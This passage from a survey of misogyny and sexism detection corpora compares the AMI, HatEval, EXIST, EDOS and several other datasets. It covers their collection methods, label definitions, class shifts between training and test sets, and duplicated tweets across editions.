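For both 2018 tasks, the organisers collected tweets by searching for slurs, monitoring the accounts of likely victims, and downloading the past tweets of declared misogynists. The likely victims included well-known feminists and women harassed in Gamergate, an online campaign against women in the video game world.

These methods probably collect different kinds of misogyny. A search for slurs should find many plain insults, which are labelled "discredit". Messages to a prominent feminist are likely to be labelled "active", and a declared misogynist may write more about women in general. The organisers don't report how many tweets came from each method, so nobody can check this from the published figures.

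Most misogynous tweets in the AMI corpora are active, which may partly reflect how they were collected, since monitoring the accounts of individual women turns up tweets aimed at individual women. Pamungkas and colleagues take the active majority as support for Kate Manne's view that misogyny mainly punishes individual women who break patriarchal norms. In one of the AMI test sets, however, most of the misogynous tweets are passive.

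For the first task, the organisers collected 83 million English and 72 million Spanish tweets between July and November 2017, then kept those in which certain keywords occurred together. For the second task, they applied a similar filter to tweets from the same period, which left 10,000 tweets per language, and they released 5,000 of them. Pamungkas and colleagues argue that using three collection methods partly offsets the bias of a keyword search. This is true of collection, but the later filter also relied on keywords and applied to tweets from all three methods.

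The labelling differed too. For the first task, two annotators labelled part of the corpus and a third settled disagreements. Paid crowdworkers labelled the rest by majority vote. For the second task, six experts labelled the corpora.

### Two English scores under one scheme

The first AMI task covered English and Spanish. It took place at IberEval 2018, an evaluation campaign for Spanish and other Iberian languages. Eleven teams took part, according to *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018* (Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino, 2018). Pamungkas, Cignarella and their colleagues won the misogynous-or-not subtask in both languages, with an accuracy of 0.913 in English and 0.815 in Spanish. The second task, at EVALITA 2018, covered English and Italian, and the best accuracies were 0.704 in English and 0.844 in Italian.

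Part of the English gap comes from the different class shares. Labelling every tweet "not misogynous" would be right for 61% of the IberEval test set and 54% of the EVALITA one. But the IberEval winners avoided almost four fifths of the errors this would produce, and the EVALITA winners little more than a third.

Nor were the IberEval teams simply better. The team that scored 0.913 at IberEval also entered EVALITA, where its best English run scored 0.621. Pamungkas and colleagues later tested the same types of classifier on both corpora:

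| Classifier | IberEval English accuracy | EVALITA English accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine using single words | 0.788 | 0.602 |
| Support vector machine of the type that won at IberEval | 0.913 | 0.621 |
| BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text | 0.862 | 0.716 |

Every classifier did much worse on the EVALITA tweets, so the main cause must lie in the corpora.

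The winning IberEval classifier used only the number and presence of swear words, and the presence of sexist slurs, words for women, hashtags and links. It still beat BERT by five points, so the misogynous tweets in this test set must differ from the rest in some superficial way. Swearing is one likely difference, and links or hashtags may be others, perhaps because of how the organisers found the tweets. The same approach was of little use on the EVALITA test set.

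The IberEval test set also seems to have been easier than the training set. *Exploration of Misogyny in Spanish and English tweets*, by Frenda, Ghanem and Montes-y-Gómez, describes the system that came second in English. Its accuracy was 80.1% in five-fold cross-validation on the English training tweets and 87.1% on the official test set. In Spanish the gain was only two points, from 79.4% to 81.4%.

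The two English corpora also overlap. Pamungkas and colleagues found that 656 of the 726 tweets in the IberEval test set are in the EVALITA training set. Anyone who trains a classifier on that training set and tests it on the IberEval test set without removing the duplicates will be testing it mostly on its own training data.

A score "on AMI" therefore means little unless the paper also names the edition and the language.

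### Different classes in training and test

The percentages below for the English corpora come from counts reported by Pamungkas and colleagues. Those for behaviours and targets are shares of the misogynous tweets only.

| | IberEval training | IberEval test | EVALITA training | EVALITA test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misogynous | 48% | 39% | 45% | 46% |
| Discredit | 60% | 43% | 57% | 31% |
| Sexual harassment and threats | 26% | 11% | 20% | 10% |
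| Stereotype and objectification | 9% | 25% | 10% | 30% |
| Dominance | 3% | 10% | 8% | 27% |
| Derailing | 2% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| Active target | 60% | 37% | 59% | 87% |

At EVALITA the share of misogynous tweets is nearly the same in training and test, but the mix of misogyny types differs. Discredit falls from 57% to 31%, while dominance rises from 8% to 27% and stereotypes from 10% to 30%. A random split of one labelled corpus would usually put the two discredit figures within about five points of each other. The organisers must have selected or labelled the test tweets differently, but they don't explain how in the overview.

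This shift makes the behaviour harder to predict. A program that labelled every misogynous tweet "discredit" would be right for 57% in the training set and 31% in the test set. More sophisticated classifiers also tend to favour the labels that were common in training. In the EVALITA subtask on behaviours and targets, the best English score, an average of two macro-F1 scores, was 0.406, and only two runs beat the organisers' simple baseline of 0.370. The organisers blame the low scores on overlap between categories, which is surely part of the reason, but the shift in classes probably contributed too.

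It may also affect the easier question of whether a tweet is misogynous. A classifier that has learned misogyny mainly from insults may miss a claim that women are irrational. In *A Checkpoint on Multilingual Misogyny Identification*, Muti and Barrón-Cedeño (2022) trained a BERT model on the EVALITA English tweets. "Hysterical" occurred in 47 of the tweets the model got wrong, of which 27 were misogynous tweets it missed and 20 were harmless tweets it flagged. The word is an old stereotype about women but not a slur, so a list of swear words would not help.

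The shift cannot explain the whole gap between 0.913 and 0.704, because the IberEval test set also has fewer insults and more stereotypes than its training set. The two test sets differ most in their targets. From training to test, the share of active tweets falls from 60% to 37% at IberEval but rises from 59% to 87% at EVALITA. Whether this makes the EVALITA tweets harder to classify is unknown, but a researcher could check by comparing the errors on active and passive tweets.

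The Spanish corpus is more stable. Discredit rises from 59% to 69% of its misogynous tweets, dominance falls from 18% to 13%, and the active share barely changes. In Italian, stereotypes are the largest class in both sets, but discredit falls from 35% to 20% and sexual harassment rises from 24% to 33%. The organisers' baseline, which uses only single words, still reached an accuracy of 0.830 in Italian, 1.4 points below the winner. Apparently, a shift in behaviours need not make misogyny hard to detect if the vocabulary still indicates it.

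### EVALITA 2020: aggressiveness and made-up sentences

The 2020 edition, *AMI @ EVALITA2020* (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, 2020), was in Italian only. It dropped the five behaviours and the target, and added a label for whether a misogynous tweet is aggressive. A tweet counts as aggressive if it threatens, encourages or alludes to violence or hostility against women, calls for isolating women because of their bodies or minds, or justifies aggression against them.

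They also reworded the definition of "misogynous", dropping the words "or prejudice" and listing the forms that hatred of women can take: insults, sexual harassment, threats, stereotypes, objectification and denying male responsibility. The list omits dominance, one of the five behaviours in 2018. The change seems to have had almost no effect on the labels. The 2020 training set has 2,337 misogynous tweets and 2,663 others, and the complete Italian corpus of 2018 has 2,340 and 2,660. The organisers say they took the training data from the 2018 edition, and these counts suggest they reused all of it and changed about three labels.

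The text of the 2020 overview gives 6,000 training tweets for this corpus, but the label counts add up to 5,000, so 6,000 is probably the total including the 1,000 test tweets. *SWSR* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which presents a Chinese corpus and surveys earlier ones, lists 7,000 items, apparently by adding the test set to the 6,000.

Fersini and colleagues collected the test tweets from a different period to see how well classifiers performed on new material. The class balance shifted again, with about 76% of the misogynous tweets in the training set being aggressive but only 35% of those in the test set. The best official score was 0.741, an average of the macro-F1 for misogyny and the macro-F1 for aggressiveness. It isn't directly comparable with the 2018 Italian score of 0.844, which is an accuracy. Fersini and colleagues report that aggressiveness lowered the scores.

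The other addition was a test for bias. If "girlfriend" occurs mostly in abusive tweets in the training set, a classifier may flag every tweet that contains the word. Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended bias in misogyny detection*, had proposed measuring this with artificial sentences, and the 2020 organisers did the same in Italian. They inserted words such as "wife", "girlfriend" and "grandmother" into non-misogynous templates like "we appreciate ___" and misogynous ones like "we beat ___". The resulting set had 2,014 sentences for training and 1,908 for testing, half of them misogynous. A fair classifier should separate misogynous from non-misogynous sentences equally well whichever word is inserted.

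About 39% of the predictions for sentences about grandmothers were wrong, including some for "nonne belle" (beautiful grandmothers). A team from Google's Jigsaw unit got the best score by further training its classifier on Wikipedia sentences that used some of the same words in harmless contexts.

One of the templates states that the women in question "should be protected", and the organisers label it not misogynous. In Jha and Mamidi's scheme, the belief that women need men's protection is benevolent sexism. A classifier that detected benevolent sexism well could therefore lose points on this test. Both labels are reasonable under their own definitions, so "not misogynous" cannot be treated as equivalent to "not sexist".

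### HatEval: women and immigrants in one corpus

HatEval, a shared task at the evaluation campaign SemEval 2019, extended the AMI approach to a second target. Basile, Bosco and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 5*, define hate speech as communication that disparages people because of a characteristic such as race, gender, nationality or religion. The corpus covers only hate speech against women and against immigrants, in English and Spanish. It has three binary labels:

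- hate speech: whether the tweet contains hate speech against women or immigrants
- target range: whether a hateful tweet is about an individual or a group
- aggressiveness: whether the writer of a hateful tweet is aggressive

HatEval's target range label corresponds to AMI's active and passive, but HatEval has no equivalent of AMI's five behaviours. In HatEval, hate speech doesn't have to be aggressive. In one of the organisers' examples, labelled hateful, group and not aggressive, the writer asks why so many women are riding the subway when they should be making sandwiches. AMI would presumably label it as a stereotype.

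The corpus has 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. Across both languages, 10,509 are about women and 9,091 about immigrants. (The paper gives 1,991 Spanish training tweets about immigrants, but the totals only add up with 1,791, the figure Pamungkas and colleagues report.) About 42% of the tweets are hateful, because the organisers selected a higher proportion of hateful tweets to balance the classes. Only about 10% of the tweets they originally labelled were hateful.

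Most of HatEval's training tweets about women come from the two AMI tasks of 2018. Pamungkas and colleagues found that HatEval's English training set contains 636 of the 1,000 tweets in the EVALITA test set and 489 of the 726 in the IberEval test set. HatEval replaced Twitter's identifiers with new numbers, so researchers have to compare the tweets' text to find the duplicates.

Hateful tweets about women and about immigrants differ greatly in their other labels. In the English training and development sets combined, 65% of the hateful tweets about women are about an individual, compared with 6% of those about immigrants. Only 30% of those about women are aggressive, compared with 55% of those about immigrants. A combined score therefore covers two rather different kinds of hate.

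Researchers cannot reliably separate the tweets about women from those about immigrants in the released data. Each row contains a number, the text and the three labels, with no column for which of the two groups the tweet concerns. The target range label, which marks an individual or a group, is a poor substitute. Among the hateful English training tweets, 93% of those about an individual concern women, but so do 29% of those about a group. For tweets that are not hateful, which make up more than half of the corpus, the label gives no information. Sorting by keywords would work better, since "refugee" and "#buildthatwall" usually indicate immigrants and "bitch" usually indicates women, but some tweets mention both. One of the organisers' examples accuses refugees of raping "our wives or girlfriends", and a search for words about women would put it in the wrong group.

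Pamungkas and colleagues give separate counts and test classifiers on the tweets about women alone. This was probably possible because two of them, Valerio Basile and Viviana Patti, also helped to organise HatEval. Other researchers would have to get the missing labels from the organisers or sort the tweets by hand.

The official results combine both targets, so they do not show how well any system detected hate speech against women. In English the best macro-F1 was 0.651, well ahead of the second-best team's 0.571, and in Spanish it was 0.730. Basile and colleagues also examined the 569 English test tweets, nearly a fifth of the test set, that the top three systems all got wrong. Of these, 89% were harmless tweets that the systems had flagged as hateful. In one, a writer affectionately quotes her mother calling herself a "Bitch" while showing off new shoes.

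The aggressiveness label needs care in Spanish. In the Spanish training data, 88% of the hateful tweets about women are aggressive, against 30% in English. The number of aggressive tweets also equals the number about an individual, 1,163. The annotators may have judged every attack on an individual to be aggressive and no others, but a copying error is possible. Anyone using these labels should check whether the two columns are identical for tweets about women.

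### Arabic tweets and memes

Later projects adapted the AMI behaviours to Arabic tweets. Let-Mi, a corpus of 6,550 tweets in Levantine Arabic, separates sexual harassment from threats of violence and adds "damning", for curses that wish harm on women. ArMI, a 2021 shared task, uses the same behaviours for 9,833 Arabic tweets. According to Jiang and colleagues, its subtasks derive from Let-Mi, so researchers should check for shared tweets before combining the two corpora.

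MAMI (Multimedia Automatic Misogyny Identification), a shared task at SemEval 2022, applied misogyny identification to memes, which combine an image with text. Its four types of misogyny are shaming, stereotype, objectification and violence. MAMI splits AMI's "stereotype and objectification" into two labels and has no label for dominance or derailing. It is multi-label, so a meme can be labelled as both stereotype and objectification.

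The table below combines training, development and test sets. Percentages for behaviours, targets and aggressiveness are shares of the misogynous or hateful items only.

| Corpus | Year | Language | Source | Labels | Items | Class shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI IberEval | 2018 | English | Twitter: keywords, accounts of likely victims, histories of declared misogynists | misogynous or not; five behaviours; active or passive | 3,977 | misogynous 46.5%; discredit 57.6%, harassment and threats 23.9%, stereotype 11.3%, dominance 4.2%, derailing 3.1%; active 56.5% |
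| AMI IberEval | 2018 | Spanish | as above | as above | 4,138 | misogynous 49.9%; discredit 61.3%, dominance 17.2%, harassment and threats 12.1%, stereotype 8.1%, derailing 1.3%; active 88.4% |
| AMI EVALITA | 2018 | English | as above, with some of the same tweets as IberEval | as above | 5,000 | misogynous 44.9%; discredit 51.4%, harassment and threats 17.6%, stereotype 14.2%, dominance 12.1%, derailing 4.6%; active 65.0% |
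| AMI EVALITA | 2018 | Italian | Twitter: the same three methods | as above | 5,000 | misogynous 46.8%; stereotype 36.0%, discredit 31.5%, harassment and threats 25.7%, dominance 5.6%, derailing 1.1%; active 92.6% |
| AMI EVALITA | 2020 | Italian | Twitter: apparently the whole 2018 Italian corpus, plus 1,000 new tweets | misogynous or not; aggressive or not | 6,000, plus 3,922 artificial sentences | misogynous 47.3%; aggressive 69.1% |
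| HatEval | 2019 | English | Twitter: the same three methods, with many AMI tweets | hateful or not; individual or group; aggressive or not | 13,000, half about women | about women: hateful 44.0%; individual 68.3%, aggressive 31.0%. About immigrants: hateful 40.3% |
| HatEval | 2019 | Spanish | as above | as above | 6,600, of which 4,009 about women | about women: hateful 41.5%; individual 89.1%, aggressive 88.6%. About immigrants: hateful 41.5% |
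| Let-Mi | 2021 | Arabic (Levantine) | Twitter | misogynous or not; adapted AMI behaviours | 6,550 | not given by Jiang and colleagues |
| ArMI | 2021 | Arabic | Twitter | as above | 9,833 | not given by Jiang and colleagues |
| MAMI | 2022 | English | memes from the web | misogynous or not; shaming, stereotype, objectification, violence | 11,000 | misogynous 50% |

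## Detailed categories of sexism: EXIST, EDOS and later corpora

The AMI organisers looked for hatred of women, and their label set has no type for a sexist compliment. Two later projects cover subtle prejudice as well as open hatred. EXIST, a series of shared tasks in English and Spanish, began in 2021. Kirk and colleagues released their corpus of Reddit and Gab comments, usually called EDOS, for a 2023 shared task of the same name (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism). The two projects treat complaints about sexism differently. A woman's post describing how she was harassed counts as "sexist" under the EXIST scheme but "not sexist" under the EDOS scheme.

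### What EXIST counts as sexist

EXIST's definition of sexism comes from the Oxford dictionary, as did Jha and Mamidi's. In *Overview of EXIST 2021*, Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2021) argue that most earlier work dealt only with hostile, explicit sexism. They wanted detectors to also find sexism that sounds friendly or funny. Their example of the friendly kind advises readers to treat women "like a fragile glass".

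A dictionary definition is too loose for labelling tweets, so annotators answered a more specific question. *Overview of EXIST 2023* (Plaza, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues, 2023) prints the guidelines, under which an annotator answers "yes" if a tweet is sexist itself, describes a sexist situation, or criticises sexist behaviour.

The 2021 overview already included reports and descriptions of sexist events in the "sexist" label, but did not mention criticism of sexism. The 2023 wording is therefore broader, but it is hard to apply consistently. In one of the guidelines' examples of a tweet that is *not* sexist, the writer tells people who use the word "feminazi" that they can debate alone. This objection to a sexist slur looks like criticism of sexist behaviour.

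Whether such a broad positive class is useful depends on the purpose. A sociologist measuring how often sexism comes up on Twitter would want victims' reports included. A moderator removing posts would not, because a classifier trained on this label may flag women's reports of harassment as well as the harassment itself.

### Direct, reported and judgemental

In 2023 the organisers added a label for the writer's intention, which separates these cases. Each sexist tweet gets one of three:

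- *Direct*: the tweet is itself sexist or encourages sexism. In one example, the writer says women should be influencers instead of programmers because that is their "natural strength".
- *Reported*: the writer describes a sexist event that happened to herself or to other women. A teacher, for instance, writes that a pupil could not believe he had lost a race to a girl.
- *Judgemental*: the writer describes sexism in order to condemn it, as in a complaint that women still earn 25% less than men.

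The last two are easy to confuse. The guidelines give "As usual, the woman was the one quitting her job" as the start of a judgemental tweet, although the sentence also reports an event. Only "as usual" suggests that the writer disapproves.

Annotators agreed sufficiently on the intention of 3,163 tweets. Of these, 59.9% are direct, 20.8% reported and 19.3% judgemental, so in two fifths the writer is describing or opposing someone else's sexism. The direct share is lower among the individual votes, at about half.

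The organisers' search terms probably raised the number of reports. Plaza and colleagues took some terms from hashtags that women use to report sexism, and others from the Everyday Sexism Project, a website that collects personal accounts. Different terms could have produced a much smaller share of reports under the same definitions.

A score on the yes-or-no question therefore doesn't show how well a classifier finds sexist writers. To measure that, researchers can look at its results on the 1,894 direct tweets, although these are fewer than half of the 3,979 that a majority of annotators labelled sexist.

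### The five types

Annotators also record what kind of sexism a tweet contains. The type definitions have stayed nearly the same since 2021.

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological and inequality | Discrediting feminism, denying that women and men are unequal, or presenting men as the victims | A tweet calling feminism a war on men |
| Stereotyping and dominance | Claims that women suit certain roles or are unfit for certain tasks, or that men are superior | "Woman driving, be careful!" |
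| Objectification | Treating women as objects, or demanding that they meet a physical standard | A tweet mocking the looks of Black sex workers |
| Sexual violence | Sexual suggestions, requests for sexual favours, harassment and assault | A tweet telling a woman that the writer wants to touch her breasts |
| Misogyny and non-sexual violence | Hatred of women and violence towards them | A tweet excusing domestic abuse if the wife is "a bitch" |

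Some of these names are misleading. "Sexual violence" includes unwanted suggestions that involve no threat. "Misogyny" is one of five types in EXIST, whereas in the AMI corpora it names the whole positive class. A tweet telling women to go back to the kitchen is misogynous under the AMI scheme, but in EXIST it would be "stereotyping and dominance".

The type describes the sexism that a tweet mentions, whatever the writer thinks of it. The guidelines' examples of "misogyny and non-sexual violence" include a tweet that condemns violence against women by insulting any man who grabs a woman by the throat. A researcher who collects all the EXIST tweets with this label as examples of misogyny would also collect some that oppose it.

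EXIST has no separate type for benevolent sexism. The advice about fragile glass would probably count as stereotyping, since the 2021 definition lists "tender" and "loving" among the roles assigned to women. Researchers would have to read the tweets to separate such cases from hostile stereotypes, such as the one about women drivers.

In EXIST 2021 and 2022, each sexist post had exactly one type. Since 2023, a tweet can have several. A tweet gets a type if at least two of its six annotators choose it, but it needs four votes to be labelled sexist. The 2023 corpus has 7,730 type labels, nearly two for every tweet labelled sexist.

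| Type | Share of type labels, 2021 | Share of type labels, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological and inequality | 26.3% | 22.1% |
| Stereotyping and dominance | 22.5% | 27.3% |
| Misogyny and non-sexual violence | 20.4% | 16.7% |
| Sexual violence | 16.2% | 12.9% |
| Objectification | 14.6% | 21.1% |

Objectification was the rarest type in EXIST 2021, when annotators had to choose one, and almost as common as the ideological type in EXIST 2023, when they could choose several. This may be because it often accompanies another type that annotators found more important. The tweets and search terms also changed between the two editions, so the new rule may not be the only cause. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to relabel the 2021 posts under the 2023 rule.

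### Six editions, two sets of tweets

| Edition | Posts | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,363 tweets and 982 Gab posts | First edition, with one type per post |
| 2022 | The 2021 corpus for training, 1,058 new tweets for testing | Trained experts labelled the test set |
| 2023 | 10,034 new tweets | Intention labels, several types per tweet, all annotators' votes published |
| 2024 | The 2023 tweets, plus about 5,000 memes | Memes are direct or judgemental, never reported |
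| 2025 | The same tweets and memes, plus 3,198 TikTok videos | Videos use the same labels as memes |
| 2026 | Memes and videos only | Measurements of viewers' physical reactions |

The first edition of EXIST tested whether classifiers trained on Twitter also work on Gab, a network with little moderation. All 982 Gab posts are in the test set. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues selected the tweets so that about half would be sexist, but they kept nearly all the Gab posts they had labelled, and 57.5% of those are sexist. Neither percentage measures how sexist the network is, because the Twitter figure was a design choice and the Gab figure depends on the search terms.

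The Spanish Gab posts are an unusual sample. The organisers found results for only 38 of their Spanish search terms on Gab. Stereotypes make up 13 of the 265 sexist posts (5%), compared with 25% in the Spanish training tweets. Sexual violence makes up 27%, compared with 10% in the tweets. A classifier could do badly on these posts because of the mix of types, even if it handled Gab's writing style well.

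The 2022 test set differs from its training set in a similar way, though less sharply. Among posts labelled with a type of sexism, ideological sexism rises from 26% in the training set to 35% in the test set, and misogyny falls from 20% to 12%, according to the counts in *Overview of EXIST 2022*, by Rodríguez-Sánchez, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues (2022). The overview gives a total of 12,403 posts, but its class counts add up to 12,390. All 13 missing posts belong to the test set.

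For 2023 the organisers collected new tweets and took more care to vary them. They used 183 Spanish and 163 English search terms, drew about the same number of tweets for each, and kept only one tweet per author. A classifier therefore cannot do well by recognising prolific accounts, as it can on Waseem and Hovy's corpus. The training tweets date from September 2021 to February 2022, the development set from May 2022, and the test set from August and September 2022.

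The 2025 edition has 6,920 training, 1,038 development and 2,076 test tweets, and Plaza and colleagues state that these are the 2023 tweets. (Their overview gives a total of 7,727 English tweets, but the English counts for the three parts add up to 4,727, which also fits the overall total of 10,034.) Readers can easily miss the reuse because each edition has its own name. Alajmi and Pergola (*When in Doubt, Consult*, 2025) chose the EXIST 2025 tweets as a benchmark partly because they are "annually updated", but no tweet in the set is later than September 2022.

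Mistaking one corpus for two can also affect an experiment. Labadie-Tamayo, Böck and colleagues (2025), in *FHSTP@EXIST 2025 Benchmark*, trained one of their classifiers on the 2025 tweets plus data from 2022 and 2024. The 2024 training set has 3,260 English and 3,660 Spanish posts, the same numbers as the 2025 set, so they were almost certainly adding copies of tweets they already had. They also list the 2024 development set among the extra data. If they trained on it, they were tuning the classifier on tweets they had already used to train it. This would not have inflated their official test scores, because they did not have the test labels.

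EXIST 2026, the latest edition, has no tweets. It keeps the definition and the five types, and adds recordings of people looking at the memes and videos. To capture reactions that people don't put into words, the organisers tracked participants' eyes with glasses, their heart rate with a smartwatch, and their brain's electrical activity with a headset. They also removed duplicate memes, which leaves 5,037. The total of 8,294 memes and videos on their website still matches the 2025 figures, so it appears to include the duplicates.

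### EDOS: one label, four categories, eleven vectors

Kirk and colleagues collected posts from two places where they expected a wider range of sexism than on Twitter. Half of the 20,000 come from Gab and half from 24 Reddit forums in the "manosphere", a group of communities for men who are hostile to feminism. These men include incels (men who blame women for their lack of a sex life), men's rights activists and pick-up artists. The posts date from August 2016 to October 2018.

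Kirk and colleagues define sexism to include abuse that targets a woman's gender in combination with another part of her identity, so their definition covers abuse of Muslim women, for which Waseem and Hovy had no rule. Of the 20,000 posts, 4,854 are sexist. The rest include 2,098 that annotators flagged as abuse of some other group, so a classifier has to learn that a racist post isn't necessarily sexist, which Jha and Mamidi's corpus didn't require.

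The table below defines the eleven most specific types, which Kirk and colleagues call vectors, grouped into four categories. The percentages are shares of the sexist posts.

| Category | Vector | Definition | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, plans to harm and incitement (9.1%) | Threats of harm | Stating an intention or wish to harm women, including sexually or by violating their privacy | 80 |
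| | Incitement and encouragement of harm | Urging other people to harm women, or justifying such harm to them | 363 |
| Derogation (46.8%) | Descriptive attacks | Negative claims about women's abilities, looks, sexual behaviour, intellect or morals | 1,024 |
| | Aggressive and emotive attacks | Expressing disgust or hatred, including by means of gendered slurs | 961 |
| | Dehumanising attacks and overt sexual objectification | Comparing women to vermin, disease or refuse, or reducing them to sexual objects | 286 |
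| Animosity (34.3%) | Casual use of gendered slurs, profanities and insults | Using such words without meaning to attack women | 910 |
| | Immutable gender differences and gender stereotypes | Claiming that women and men differ by nature; includes most sexist jokes | 596 |
| | Backhanded gendered compliments | Seeming to praise women while implying that they are inferior or weak | 91 |
| | Condescending explanations or unwelcome advice | Explaining to women what they know better themselves | 68 |
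| Prejudiced discussion (9.8%) | Supporting mistreatment of individual women | Denying, playing down or justifying such mistreatment | 107 |
| | Supporting systemic discrimination against women as a group | Denying, playing down or justifying such discrimination | 368 |

Kirk and colleagues reserve "misogyny" for expressions of hate, so they would have had to drop much of the corpus if they had chosen it as their label. Animosity and prejudiced discussion together make up 44% of the sexist posts, and many of these, such as a remark that men's and women's brains are wired differently, contain no hatred that an annotator could point to.

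Complaints about sexism fall outside the EDOS definition because they are not abuse. Kirk and colleagues describe one post that the best systems at the shared task wrongly flagged, in which the writer is angry that women always have to entertain men to avoid being attacked. Under EXIST, the same post would be a "yes" and would probably get the label "judgemental".

EDOS and the AMI corpora also disagree about insults. EDOS treats "Stop being such a little bitch" as sexist, whoever it is addressed to, because the insult relies on a word for women. The AMI organisers gave a similar insult aimed at a male footballer as an example of a non-misogynous tweet. Casual slurs are the third-largest vector in EDOS and make up 19% of its sexist posts, so this rule changes the positive class considerably.

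### Where benevolent sexism went

Kirk and colleagues place benevolent sexism under animosity, where the vector closest to it is "backhanded gendered compliments". Only 91 posts have this label, fewer than one in 200, and 18 of them are in the test set. A classifier could miss all of those without visibly affecting its score on the yes-or-no task of detecting sexism.

But the label doesn't cover all benevolent sexism. A claim that women are naturally more caring than men would fit "immutable gender differences" better, and unsolicited advice can be well meant. The number of benevolent posts is therefore unknown, but it must lie between the 91 compliments and the 1,665 posts in the whole category.

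Compliments are probably rare in Kirk and colleagues' corpus because of how they collected posts. Forums for men who resent women are unlikely to contain much praise of women, and several of the six sampling methods relied on slurs or on scores from a toxicity detector. Jha and Mamidi found many more benevolent posts by searching for phrases typical of them. Because of these sampling methods, neither corpus shows how common benevolent sexism is online.

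### Categories that depend on tone and intention

Kirk and colleagues decided not to define their categories by the writer's motive or the effect on the reader, because motive is hard to judge from a single post and the same post harms different people differently. This is a sensible response to the problem with AMI's "discredit", which requires annotators to rule out a larger intention, and the opposite of EXIST's decision to label intention.

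The EDOS categories still depend partly on motive. A gendered slur counts as derogation if the writer is attacking women and as animosity if not, so the annotator has to guess what the writer meant. EDOS divides stereotypes by tone instead. The complaint that women's football is slow and clumsy is a descriptive attack, while the remark about brains is a stereotype under animosity. Systems at the shared task often confused these two vectors, as well as the two that involve slurs.

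The definitions also overlap on excuses for violence. Incitement includes justifying harm to other people, and prejudiced discussion includes justifying the mistreatment of a woman. Kirk and colleagues classify a comment blaming women who show skin for being raped as prejudiced discussion, though it would also fit incitement. Annotators have to choose because every sexist post gets exactly one vector. The EXIST organisers avoid this problem by allowing several types per post, but some types are then marked by two annotators and not by the other four.

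### Accounts of sexism as a separate class

Before EXIST, two projects dealt with accounts of sexism in opposite ways. *Multi-label Categorization of Accounts of Sexism using a Neural Framework* (Parikh et al., 2019) introduced a corpus made up only of such accounts. It contains 13,023 accounts from the Everyday Sexism Project, sorted into 23 overlapping categories that include body shaming, victim blaming, mansplaining and hostile work environment. An account of a boss who comments on an employee's figure and then threatens her job can have several of these labels. The corpus is useful for studying what women experience, but it has no "not sexist" class, so a classifier cannot learn to tell sexism from anything else using this corpus alone.

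Chiril and colleagues (2020) labelled about 12,000 French tweets, separating those that are sexist towards a woman or women in general from those in which someone reports sexism she has experienced or witnessed. In a paper subtitled "Reported sexist acts are not sexist", they argue that platforms that remove sexist posts should leave these reports up. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues cite the same paper for the point that sexism can appear in reported form, but they put the reports in the positive class. A classifier trained on the French corpus and one trained on EXIST could therefore disagree about every such report and each be correct under its own labelling scheme.

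### Hierarchies of misogyny and the Chinese corpus

*An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest et al., 2021) keeps "misogyny" as the top label for a corpus of 6,567 labelled Reddit posts and comments. Its second level has four kinds: misogynistic pejoratives, misogynistic treatment, misogynistic derogation and gendered personal attacks. A third level divides treatment and derogation further, for instance into threats and claims of moral inferiority. The negative class is also subdivided, with one label for posts that argue against misogyny. These posts count as negative, as they do in EDOS, but the separate label lets researchers check how a classifier handles them.

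*Annotating Online Misogyny* (Zeinert, Inie and Derczynski, 2021) presents Bajer, a corpus of about 27,900 Danish posts from Twitter, Facebook and Reddit. Annotators first decide whether a post is abusive, then whom it targets, then whether the abuse is misogynous, and finally which type it is. The types build on AMI's and add benevolent sexism and neosexism (the belief that women no longer face discrimination). This makes Bajer one of the few corpora with "misogyny" as the main label and "benevolent" beneath it. But annotators assign a type only to posts they have already called abusive, which would exclude many sexist compliments.

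The Chinese corpus SWSR, by Jiang and colleagues, has 8,969 comments from the social network Weibo, of which 34.5% are sexist. It has four categories of sexism: stereotypes based on appearance, stereotypes based on cultural background, microaggressions and sexual offences. A separate label records whether the target is an individual or women in general. Most of the other corpora consist of isolated posts, but Jiang and colleagues also released the posts under which the comments appeared, so researchers can see what a commenter was replying to.

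### Swedish, Hausa and Polish

Corpora from 2025 and 2026 extend this work to languages that had few or no such resources, and they tend to be small. BiaSWE (2025) has 450 posts from the Swedish forum Flashback. Annotators with backgrounds in the social sciences and humanities recorded whether each post is hate speech, whether it is misogynous, what type of misogyny it contains and how severe it is. The scheme labels hate speech and misogyny separately, so a post can be misogynous without being hate speech. AMI, which defines misogyny as hate or prejudice, does not make this distinction.

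*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) describes a corpus that began with questions to native speakers about how people express sexism in everyday talk. A translated English corpus would have missed sexist idioms that exist only in Hausa, though it would have been cheaper.

The Polish corpus shows how much a small collection can depend on one event. Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, collected 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Two language models labelled them, and an expert decided where the models disagreed. Each comment has one of three labels:

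- *Misogyny* (43.5%): hostility, contempt or deep prejudice towards women, or towards one woman because of her gender
- *Gender stereotyping* (5.1%): general claims about women's character, abilities or roles, without open hostility
- *Neutral* (51.4%): neither of these

The first two labels resemble "hostile" and "benevolent", but the second also covers unflattering stereotypes. Gajewska's example is a saying that a peasant woman can leave the barn but the barn will never leave her. This is an openly contemptuous insult about class and rural origins, so it fits the definition of stereotyping poorly. The category has only 44 comments, so a few doubtful labels would change it noticeably.

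Gajewska chose discussions of a famous woman because they attract sexist remarks that a keyword search would miss. This worked, since nearly half of the comments are misogynous or stereotyping. The drawback is that a classifier trained on these comments may learn how people insult Lewandowska but little about how they insult anyone else, which is the same problem that *My Kitchen Rules* caused for Waseem and Hovy.

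### Video

In a video, the sexism may be in the speech, the caption, the images or a combination of these. The TikTok videos in EXIST 2025 have the same labels as the memes, but were collected differently from the tweets. Plaza and colleagues searched for 185 Spanish and 61 English hashtags. The collection averages about 10 videos per hashtag in Spanish and 22 in English, so the English part covers a narrower range of topics for its size. They split the videos by date and kept all of each author's videos on the same side of the split.

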